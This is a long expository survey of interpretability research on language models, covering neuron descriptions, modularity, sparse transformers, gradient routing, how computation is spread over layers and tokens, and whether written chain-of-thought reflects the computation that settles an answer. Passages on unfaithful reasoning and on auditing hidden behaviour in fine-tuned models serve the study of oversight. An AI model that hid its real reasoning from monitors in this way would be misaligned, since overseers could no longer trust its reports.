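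### What labels leave out

Correct neuron labels don't determine what a network computes. The exclusive-or network described earlier subtracts twice its second neuron's output from its first neuron's output. If it subtracted the second output just once, it would compute "or" instead, although neither neuron's label would change.

Anyone can look up the weights, but there are too many to read. With 286,000 neurons, there are about 41 billion possible pairs. Many of those pairs have little or no effect on each other, and Tigges and colleagues trace a neuron's strongest connections to find its modes. But their simulation test measures how well a description can stand in for the neuron it describes. The proper test of whether the descriptions together account for the computation would be to replace every neuron in the model with its description at once and measure how well the result still works.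 That would be much harder, because errors in one layer would disturb the next.

The same difficulty arises with facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that changing a few neurons usually does not disrupt a model's recall of a fact. Most of the neurons that matter represent something related to the fact, so the researchers conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable. However, neurons for "California", "capital" and "government" are consistent with both Sacramento and Los Angeles, so an account of why the model prefers Sacramento has to include how much each neuron adds to each answer.

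Attention is missing altogether from a list of MLP neurons. In the sentence about the athlete and the managers, an attention head has to bring the information that "athlete" is singular to the place where the model chooses the verb. Arora and colleagues held attention patterns fixed when they estimated each neuron's effect, and let the heads run normally when they tested the circuit. Their 200 neurons therefore do the task with the help of heads that the circuit doesn't list. (The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 had the opposite gap, since it listed attention heads and left out the MLP blocks.)

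### When a neuron fires and what it does

A description can predict when a neuron fires and still miss what the neuron is for. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

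The example supports Cammarata in one respect, because a neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs has a single effect. An active neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream, so its output can be simpler than the list of texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

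But the example also shows a weakness in the tests of descriptions. All three tests in Tigges and colleagues' study concern when the neuron fires or how strongly. Even in the simulation test, which measures the effect on the loss, the model uses the neuron's real output vector. A description of the John neuron that never mentioned John could therefore do well on all three.

For some purposes, individual neurons are useful even when the rest of the network is unexplained. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. These generally worked better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

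### Texts that nobody tried

The descriptions also depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so the descriptions need to hold on unusual text. The post suggests trying gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. Its proposed standard is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

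Rare modes are easy to miss even in ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. If a mode accounts for one firing in 10,000 and an agent looks at 200 randomly chosen firings, the agent has about a 2% chance of seeing it.

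## Whether networks divide into modules, and training them to

Even with a good label on every neuron, an account of what a large model does at one token can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Engineers can describe their own systems more briefly because they build them from modules. A mechanic, for example, can replace a car's battery without thinking about its brakes. If training also produced modules, researchers could explain each one separately and then explain how they work together.

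"Module" has two meanings. A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to everything else. A functional module is a part that does one job and that the network reuses whenever that job comes up. A company whose two branches never communicate is modular in structure, but if each branch runs its own payroll, the company has no functional module for payroll. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that graph theory's measure of modularity differs in important ways from what engineers mean by the word.

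### Why modules would shorten an account

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts interact strongly within subsystems and only weakly between them. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles in each room are about equally warm, though the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperature changes.

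The same structure would shorten an account of a network. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the neurons belong to 20 modules of 50, and each module affects the others only through its overall output, there are 24,500 pairs of neurons inside the modules and 190 pairs of modules to explain, about a twentieth as many.

The account would also be easier to check, because researchers could test one module at a time. Simon illustrates this advantage with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who has to get all ten right at once needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500.

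Simon thought that complex systems without this structure might largely escape human understanding. He expected them to be rare in nature, because evolution works much faster when it can build on parts that are already stable. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so his argument doesn't show that networks will be nearly decomposable.

### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules in image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph, with the size of each weight as the strength of a connection, and used an algorithm to sort the neurons into 12 clusters. Their score, the n-cut, adds up the share of each cluster's connections that lead outside it:

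n-cut = Σᵢ (strength of connections leaving cluster *i*) / (total strength of connections at cluster *i*'s neurons)

The score is 0 if no connections cross between clusters and 12 if all of them do. Small MLPs scored 10.2 to 10.4 before training, so about 86% of a typical cluster's connection strength led outside it. Training usually lowered the score.

Uneven weights can create clusters by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured how clustered the shuffled networks were. Well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. Smaller networks gave mixed results, depending on how the researchers had trained them.

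In one experiment, the clusters seemed to reflect the task. Some networks had to add two different digits shown side by side, which they could do by processing each digit separately. These networks were more clustered, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks that saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it.

The clusters are still far from separate. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper from the same project, calls trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Clusters in the weights also don't guarantee simpler computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) describes a vision transformer that researchers pruned by deleting most of its weights. Pruning made the remaining weights more modular, but not the computation. The circuits for the model's decisions contained fewer weights only because the whole model did,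 and their share of the remaining weights was at least as large as before.

### Learning to add twice

To find functional modules, researchers have to give the network a task and see which weights it uses. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. The mask's training rewards performance on one subtask and penalises every weight kept, which leaves a small subnetwork for that subtask. A modular network should use different weights for different subtasks and the same weights when a subtask recurs.

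The networks partly met the first condition. Those that learned both addition and multiplication shared fewer weights between the two operations in their middle layers than at their inputs and outputs.

They failed the second. The researchers trained networks to do two additions, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each. A programmer would write one adder and use it twice, but the networks learned two. In a simple network without memory, deleting the weights for one sum did little harm to the other:

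| Weights deleted | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |
| Those needed for *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% |

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because the network would have to send both pairs of numbers to the same weights. In an ordinary network, the weights that route information also transform it, so the two pairs tend to arrive in different forms. An account of such a network has to describe addition twice, and a researcher who found one adder would have no reason to suspect the other. But these networks were tiny, and attention gives transformers a built-in way to move information, which might make reuse easier.

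### Units for language and reasoning

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing brain activity when people read sentences with activity when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to language models. They used 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 words long, and recorded every entry of the residual stream after each layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer has 131,072 of these "units". They defined the model's language network as the units that responded most strongly to sentences over non-words.

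They then removed the top 1% of these units in ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B normally continues with "jumps over the lazy dog", but without its language units it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Removing the same number of random units left the sentence intact. Removing even 0.125% of the units caused a large drop on tests of grammar and language understanding (0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units).

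This shows that the language units matter, but it is weaker evidence that they do only one job, because a model that can't form a sentence will also fail a maths question that requires a written answer. Similar tests for reasoning and for understanding other people's beliefs were less successful. Removing the units picked out for reasoning did more harm than removing random units in only three of the ten models, and removing those picked out for understanding beliefs did so in only four.

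Newer work with larger models finds a clearer division. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each question came with a near-copy that had a different answer. For example, Ali has just won a competition in one version and lost it in the other. They used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the difference.

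The top neurons for tasks in the same domain overlapped by an average of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Removing one task's top neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in its domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The division was sharpest for language and weaker for social reasoning, where accuracy dropped by 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it. In GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, the same method separated language from everything else but didn't separate the kinds of reasoning from each other. This suggests that the division comes with ability and doesn't just reflect differences in vocabulary between domains.

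Han and colleagues also found that arithmetic problems in different formats use many of the same neurons, so large models may reuse skills more than the small networks that learned addition twice. The method probably makes the domains look more separate than they are, because it leaves out general-purpose neurons that behave the same way whether Ali wins or loses. Most of the top neurons also differ between any two tasks, even in the same domain, so "social reasoning" describes a group of tasks more than a single module that someone could explain once.

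### What the experts specialise in

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choices show exactly which experts processed each token, without further analysis. But this record explains something only if each expert has a recognisable function, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

Herbst and colleagues think experts perform narrow tasks. In their examples, experts in early layers put together parts of words, those in middle layers handle grammar, those in deeper layers retrieve knowledge about a subject, and those in the last layers enforce formatting. One expert in Baidu's ERNIE model specialises in words that join parts of a sentence, such as "and", "or" and "that".

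*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that the router sorts tokens by where they lie in activation space, and that we should not expect the resulting groups to match human categories unless training explicitly rewards it. *RouterInterp* (2026) takes a middle position, proposing that each expert covers a collection of separate, very narrow subjects. One expert might handle chemical formulas, Spanish verbs and football scores, so no single label would fit it.

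Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, explain part of the disagreement by looking at the neurons inside the experts. In six models for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, they scored each neuron by how much it added to the residual stream over a set of texts, including the weight the router gave its expert. They then kept the top-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

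Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%. Neurons specific to one domain were spread unevenly over experts that also served other domains. On average, 13% to 23% of experts had more than their share of a given domain's neurons, and together they held 66% to 83% of those neurons. The router also sent more of that domain's tokens to those experts. The ledger is therefore informative, but it can't show which of several functions an expert performed on a given token.

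These neurons also respond to more than subject matter. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form text on the same subject, the top neurons overlapped by only 35%. A neuron that looks "medical" may respond specifically to medical multiple-choice questions.

They also found that the ranking of important neurons kept changing during pretraining, even when the ranking of experts looked stable. Later training, which turns the model into an assistant, hardly changed the neuron ranking, with correlations of 0.997 to 0.998 from one checkpoint to the next. A list of important neurons made after pretraining may therefore stay largely correct, although a neuron can keep its rank while its function changes.

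### Training with almost every weight at zero

Developers can influence the structure that training produces. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained the OpenAI models that contain the quotation-mark circuit described earlier. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in these models has a few dozen connections instead of thousands, so it can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

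They compared sparse and dense models on 20 small Python coding tasks. For each task, a program removed as many parts as possible while keeping the loss at a target, usually 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. It replaced each removed part with its average over all kinds of training text. This is stricter than the test of the indirect-object circuit, which used averages over very similar sentences. At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

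One of the circuits decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two:

1. The token for an open bracket writes to three entries of the residual stream, which therefore mark where brackets open.
2. An attention head in layer 2 reads this signal. It attends equally to every token so far, so its output is the average of the signal over the text. It writes this average to a single entry of the residual stream.
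3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold. If the average is higher, the head raises the score for two closing brackets.

This explanation predicts mistakes. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. With two open brackets in 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, so the model closes both. With two in 20 tokens, the average is 0.1, so the model closes only one. The full model does make this mistake on long lists. The researchers also made it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list.

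Even this explanation leaves out 11 attention channels (single entries of a head's query, key or value) and 48 neurons that were part of the circuit. The quotation-mark circuit is cleaner, with 12 nodes and nine connections, all explained. But its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the 32 outside the circuit either do other jobs or do nothing. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day explaining each by hand.

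Three short explanations are far from an account of the whole model. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao concedes that neurons and connections picked at random from these models are generally much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits. A more optimistic follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. It also counts the zeros as explained, since they do nothing. That is reasonable, but it makes overall coverage a poor measure. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, 99.9% of the weights count as explained before anyone has explained a nonzero one.

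Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because computer chips are built to multiply full matrices, and partly because many neurons in the sparse models never activate. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues haven't been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple. They don't expect models like these ever to match the most capable ones.

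### Assigning a skill to a region

A less demanding option is to leave most of the network alone and control where it learns one skill. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this. Each training example normally updates every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of those updates, depending on what the example is about, so that chosen examples change only a chosen region.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version on a model with 64 million parameters that read children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish, then trained the model like this:

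| Training text | While the model reads it | What it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | The whole model is on | Only the Spanish region |
| Labelled English | The Spanish region is off | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | The whole model is on | Everything |

After training, they set the Spanish region to zero and measured how much Spanish was left.

Because labels are never perfect, the researchers deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With 20% unlabelled, 144 million tokens of Spanish could update the whole model. After they removed the region, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Once the region had begun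 to specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the region.

Few other methods measure so directly how much of a skill lies outside the part assigned to it. The researchers also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. A little retraining would have restored the knowledge if it had only been hidden, but it took 350 steps of retraining on biology, the same as for a model that had never seen the articles on biology or related sciences. With an existing method that removes knowledge after training, it took 50. Their method reduced the model's general knowledge by as much as losing about 5% of the training compute would have.

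The method shows where a skill is, but not how the region performs it. The region may also do other work. In the Wikipedia experiment, 90% of the text on other subjects was unlabelled, so nothing stopped the region from learning from that text. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones, and the tests measured loss instead of whether anyone could misuse the knowledge.

Moving a skill after training is much harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous biology knowledge from a finished mixture-of-experts model into new experts that developers could remove. Blocking updates to the original experts kept new knowledge out of them but left their existing knowledge in place. With this technique alone, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous biology after the new experts were removed. Two further techniques moved more of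 the knowledge, but the rest of the model still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points of the score until a separate clean-up step removed them.

### A weaker model or a partial account

A developer could in principle deploy a sparse model and account for it much better, but customers would pay at least 100 times as much for the same ability. A more realistic use of sparse models is to study them to learn about dense ones. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and to find circuits that recur in dense models. A little evidence suggests that circuits do recur, since dense models of similar ability also close too few brackets on long lists, as expected from the sparse circuit. But two models can make the same mistake for different reasons, so this doesn't show that the dense models count brackets by averaging.

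To get more direct evidence, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's record of whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark, and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark. A similar edit to make it end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. Like a transcoder, a bridged model is a replacement for the original, so it could match the original's behaviour through different computations. The researchers suggest saving compute by training the bridged model only on a narrow set of important texts, such as those that involve deception.

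In his essay, Gao also suggests making only part of a network sparse and using gradient routing to put a chosen behaviour there. For a danger that developers can name in advance, this could be better than making all or none of the network sparse, because they would accept the drawbacks of sparsity only where they needed an explanation. It wouldn't help with a danger that nobody has thought of, since someone has to label examples of a skill before training can assign it to a region.

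## How the work is spread over layers and tokens

Gradient routing lets developers choose where a small model learns a skill. Nobody makes that choice in an ordinary model, but researchers can still measure how much computation happens in each layer and at each token, and how much of that computation a given output depends on.

### Counting operations

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. In each layer, the four attention matrices take about 2.36 million multiplications per token and the two MLP matrices take 4.72 million, the same one-to-two split as in the original transformer. After the last layer, another 38.6 million multiplications produce a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

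Attention also compares each token with every position so far and averages the values there. This takes 1,536 multiplications per position in each layer, so the cost grows with the text:

| Multiplications (millions) | First token | 1,000th token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: weights | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Attention: comparing and averaging | 0.02 | 18.4 |
| MLP blocks | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Final scores | 38.6 | 38.6 |
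| Total | 123.5 | 142.0 |

Attention's share rises from 23% to 33%, even though the weights are the same. These counts can't show what the work is for, because they would be the same for a GPT-2 with random weights, which can't do anything useful. They also don't depend on whether the next word is obvious or is the answer to a hard question.

### How much of the computation an output needs

In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of this computation a model needs for a particular prediction. They treated each run as a graph, with a separate connection for what each head moves from one token to another and for each MLP block at each token. A program worked backwards from the output, kept every connection that carried a large enough vector, and set the rest to zero. The connections it kept are called a trace.

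To judge a trace, they compared its output probabilities, *T*(*v*), with the full model's, *P*(*v*), over every token *v* in the vocabulary:

error = ½ Σ |*P*(*v*) − *T*(*v*)|

If the full model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, and the trace gives them 90% and 10%, the error is 0.3. A test that checked only the top word would find no error.

The researchers then plotted the error against the share of connections kept. The area under that curve is the computation density. If the error falls in a straight line from 1 with no connections kept to 0 with all of them kept, the density is 0.5. If it falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 by the time 10% are kept, and stays there, the density is 0.05.

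They measured 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text. In every model the error fell in a roughly straight line as the traces grew, with no point at which a small trace suddenly became good enough. For OLMo 2 7B, an open model, traces with about 30% of the connections could reproduce the most likely next token but little of the rest of the distribution. Wu and Barez's circuits could be much smaller, with 1.3% of a model's connections, because the task was easier: favouring one of a few answers to an exam question.

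Density varied a lot between inputs. It reached 0.8 on a fragment about the history of economic analysis that breaks off after "Then", where almost anything could follow. Fragments that were dense in one model tended to be dense in others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Rarer words needed denser computation. In three of the five models tested for this, density fell as the preceding text got longer.

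These densities are probably too high. The program ranks connections by the size of the vectors they carry, but a large vector can be irrelevant to the prediction, so a better ranking might find smaller traces. Setting connections to zero can also put a model into states it doesn't normally reach, which makes the removed connections look more necessary than they are.

### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

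A layer can use only what the layers before it have computed. If a model solves a problem in steps within a single pass, later steps should happen in later layers, and problems with more steps should use more layers.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time while language models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, processed grade-school maths problems. Skipping a layer affected the next-token prediction about as much in either half of the model. But skipping one in the first half also changed what many later layers did, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on other layers. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction mostly independently of one another. When the researchers skipped late layers only at earlier tokens, later predictions hardly changed, so these layers seldom compute anything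 that later tokens reuse.

They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the activations at intermediate layers, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The resulting predictions began to resemble the final one about halfway through the layers.

Models didn't shift to later layers when maths problems were harder or questions had more steps. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues tried to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a separately trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model does similar computation in smaller steps.

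In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found much the same in Qwen models of four sizes. Versions trained to write long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth than ordinary ones. But the point where computing ends and refining begins depends on the measure. In one 32-billion-parameter model, layers switched from mostly erasing information to mostly strengthening it about 70% of the way up, while the top five predicted tokens began to match the final ones only after about 95%. By a third measure, the transition in a small reasoning model came at layer 1 on grade-school maths and layer 24 on competition maths.

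These studies averaged over all the tokens in an answer, which can hide differences between them. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that when a recalled fact takes several tokens to write, the first token needs more layers than the rest.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* by using questions with one-token answers. In a typical story, Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". Other stories chain up to ten relationships. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Models fine-tuned on the task generally showed clearer signs of using their depth adaptively.

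One of their results also suggests that late layers can lose a correct answer instead of refining it. In Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, the researchers used the logit lens to find the right answer in the middle layers for up to half of the ten-step stories, but the final output was right only 10% of the time. The model often printed a fill-in-the-blank line instead of an answer. The researchers think this was partly because they hadn't used the prompt format the model was trained on.

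### Removing whole layers

If late layers mostly make small adjustments, a model should survive without some of them. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed the block of consecutive layers that changed the residual stream's direction least, then briefly retrained what was left. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed fairly steady and then dropped sharply to the level of guessing:

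| Models | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Newer models give similar results. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B kept 95% of its average performance on a set of tests after losing 20% of its layers, and 91% after losing 30%. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) finds that performance collapses suddenly when pruning reaches the early and middle layers, because too few layers then remain for the right answer to overtake the wrong ones.

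The half of Llama 2 70B's layers that can be removed may still do some work. Retraining can move that work into the surviving layers, and models compensate for missing parts even without retraining. The loss on ordinary text rose steadily as Gromov and colleagues removed layers, and maths scores fell with any removal. Small adjustments may matter more in maths because the model has to write out a solution. If pruning left each token with a 99% chance of being right, a 100-token solution would have only a 37% chance of being free of errors.

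### Work done ahead of time

Computation at one token can also be useful at later ones, because the model stores each token's keys and values and uses them when it processes later tokens. A complete account therefore has to explain some of the computation at a word like "The" or "of" by how the model uses it several words later.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways that computation at one position could come to be useful at later ones. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position only because it will be useful at a later one. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help predict the next word also happen to be useful at later positions.

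To tell them apart, they changed the training. Normally, an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. They blocked those adjustments, so training improved each position only for its own prediction. On an artificial task that required summing a complicated function over ten earlier inputs, an ordinary model learned to compute the function as each input arrived. The restricted model did only slightly better than one that always answered zero.

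On ordinary text, the restriction made little difference to a model the size of GPT-2 small:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Training without pre-caching | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Reading earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the restricted model keeps 1.93 of that, or 94%. Breadcrumbs therefore account for most of the benefit at this size, but Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching became more important in larger models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. In Gemma 2, features that training had developed for later tokens contributed less to predictions several words ahead than features useful for the next word did.

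The balance also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that when small models generated strings from a grammar, their computation before each output was mostly about the next few tokens. When the models had to find a path through a graph, the same computation contained information about steps much further ahead.

### Dots that improve the answer

Researchers can give a model extra token positions for computation by adding meaningless text, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers could use such filler tokens to match the results of written reasoning on some tasks.

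More dots let a model do more computation, but they don't allow a longer chain of steps. All the dots are fixed in advance, so no result from the top layer goes back to the bottom, and a chain can't have more steps than the model has layers. Written reasoning removes this limit because each new token goes back in at the first layer. If an 80-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, the chain can pass through up to 80,000 layers.

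Some large models now benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy only from 21% to 24%.

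The researchers used the logit lens to look for intermediate results at the dots. In the tungsten example, the first number, 74, would tend to appear at the early dots and the second, 6, at later ones. The sum, 80, would appear in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, the two numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the failure was in the addition.

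To check that the model used the information at the dots, they took pairs of questions that each asked for a fact plus a number, with the same number but different facts. They copied the stored keys and values at the dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

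Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. After subtracting what was common to all questions, a program listed the tokens that showed up most strongly at the dots under the logit lens, and a language model picked out the likely values. Its picks were right 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and task. Few other methods in this area identify both where a computation happens and what it produces. But the researchers chose tasks that divide into clean steps, each resulting in a single number or name.

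In the equations, the intermediate values appeared at the filler dots in the same layer order as in a run without dots. The model seems to have spread its usual single-pass computation over more positions, as one would expect if filler can't add sequential steps.

If filler tokens improve a model's answers, that doesn't prove the model did the work at those tokens. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models a count from 1 to 100 as filler before they answered. Accuracy on four-digit multiplication rose from 72% to 82% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but several other models gained nothing. In one Qwen model, some types of filler helped with multiplication even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from accessing the question. The model can't have been doing the multiplication at those positions, so the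 filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

### When written reasoning settles the answer

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text often doesn't record the computation that decides the answer. If it did, developers could much more easily account for where a model does its cognition.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when the answer first becomes available inside two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict the final answer from the activations, and asked another language model to judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On MMLU questions, the probe was often right almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. Stopping the reasoning as soon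 as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80%, with similar accuracy.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it saved only about 30%. The probe and the reader of the text improved at nearly the same rate on these questions for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the model needed the written steps. The gap between the two was wider for GPT-OSS.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) interrupted three smaller models after every sentence and made them answer immediately. They kept only cases where reasoning had clearly helped. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Gemma 4 typically reached that sentence after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The text that followed often included doubts and rechecking, but these rarely changed the answer.

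They then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the model still gave its original answer 95% of the time. That fell to 61% when they instead changed 20% of the numbers before the jump and cut off everything after it. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because only the first version left the model an intact derivation. When they changed half of the numbers after the jump, the model gave its original answer only 72% of the time, so it was still using that part of the text.

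*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) puts the turning point later, reporting that written steps stop influencing the answer about 70% to 100% of the way through, depending on the task. The studies use different models, tasks and measures, so no single percentage describes how much of a model's written reasoning matters.

### Which sentences matter

A sentence in a model's reasoning can determine the answer before the model is able to give it. Suppose a model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits at four bits each make 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero, so the answer is 19. If the model first gets 20 and then writes "I should check the leading digit", it will probably go on to correct the answer to 19. An experimenter who interrupts after each sentence to ask for the answer would credit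 the correction, because the model can't answer correctly until then.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used this problem as a case study but measured influence differently. The researchers went back to the start of each sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. They then compared the final answers when the new sentence was similar to the original with those when it was different. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered most. Calculations had looked most important when the researchers made the model answer early, but many of them followed almost automatically from an earlier plan.

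The evidence comes from 20 pieces of reasoning by one 14-billion-parameter model. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the effect on each later one. The results correlated only weakly with those from rewriting (0.20 on average). Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention mainly captures direct effects, while rewriting a sentence also changes everything that follows from it. Developers who say a sentence "matters" therefore have to specify which effect they mean.

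### Work outside the weights

A model that acts as an agent can do some of its work in places that a study of its weights would not cover. If someone asks it to total a column of 10,000 figures, it may write a short program and run it. The weights explain why it wrote that program, but an ordinary processor does the addition. An agent can also save a plan to a file and read it back hours later, or hand part of the job to another model with different weights. A complete account of how the system reached its result has to include any such program, file or other model.

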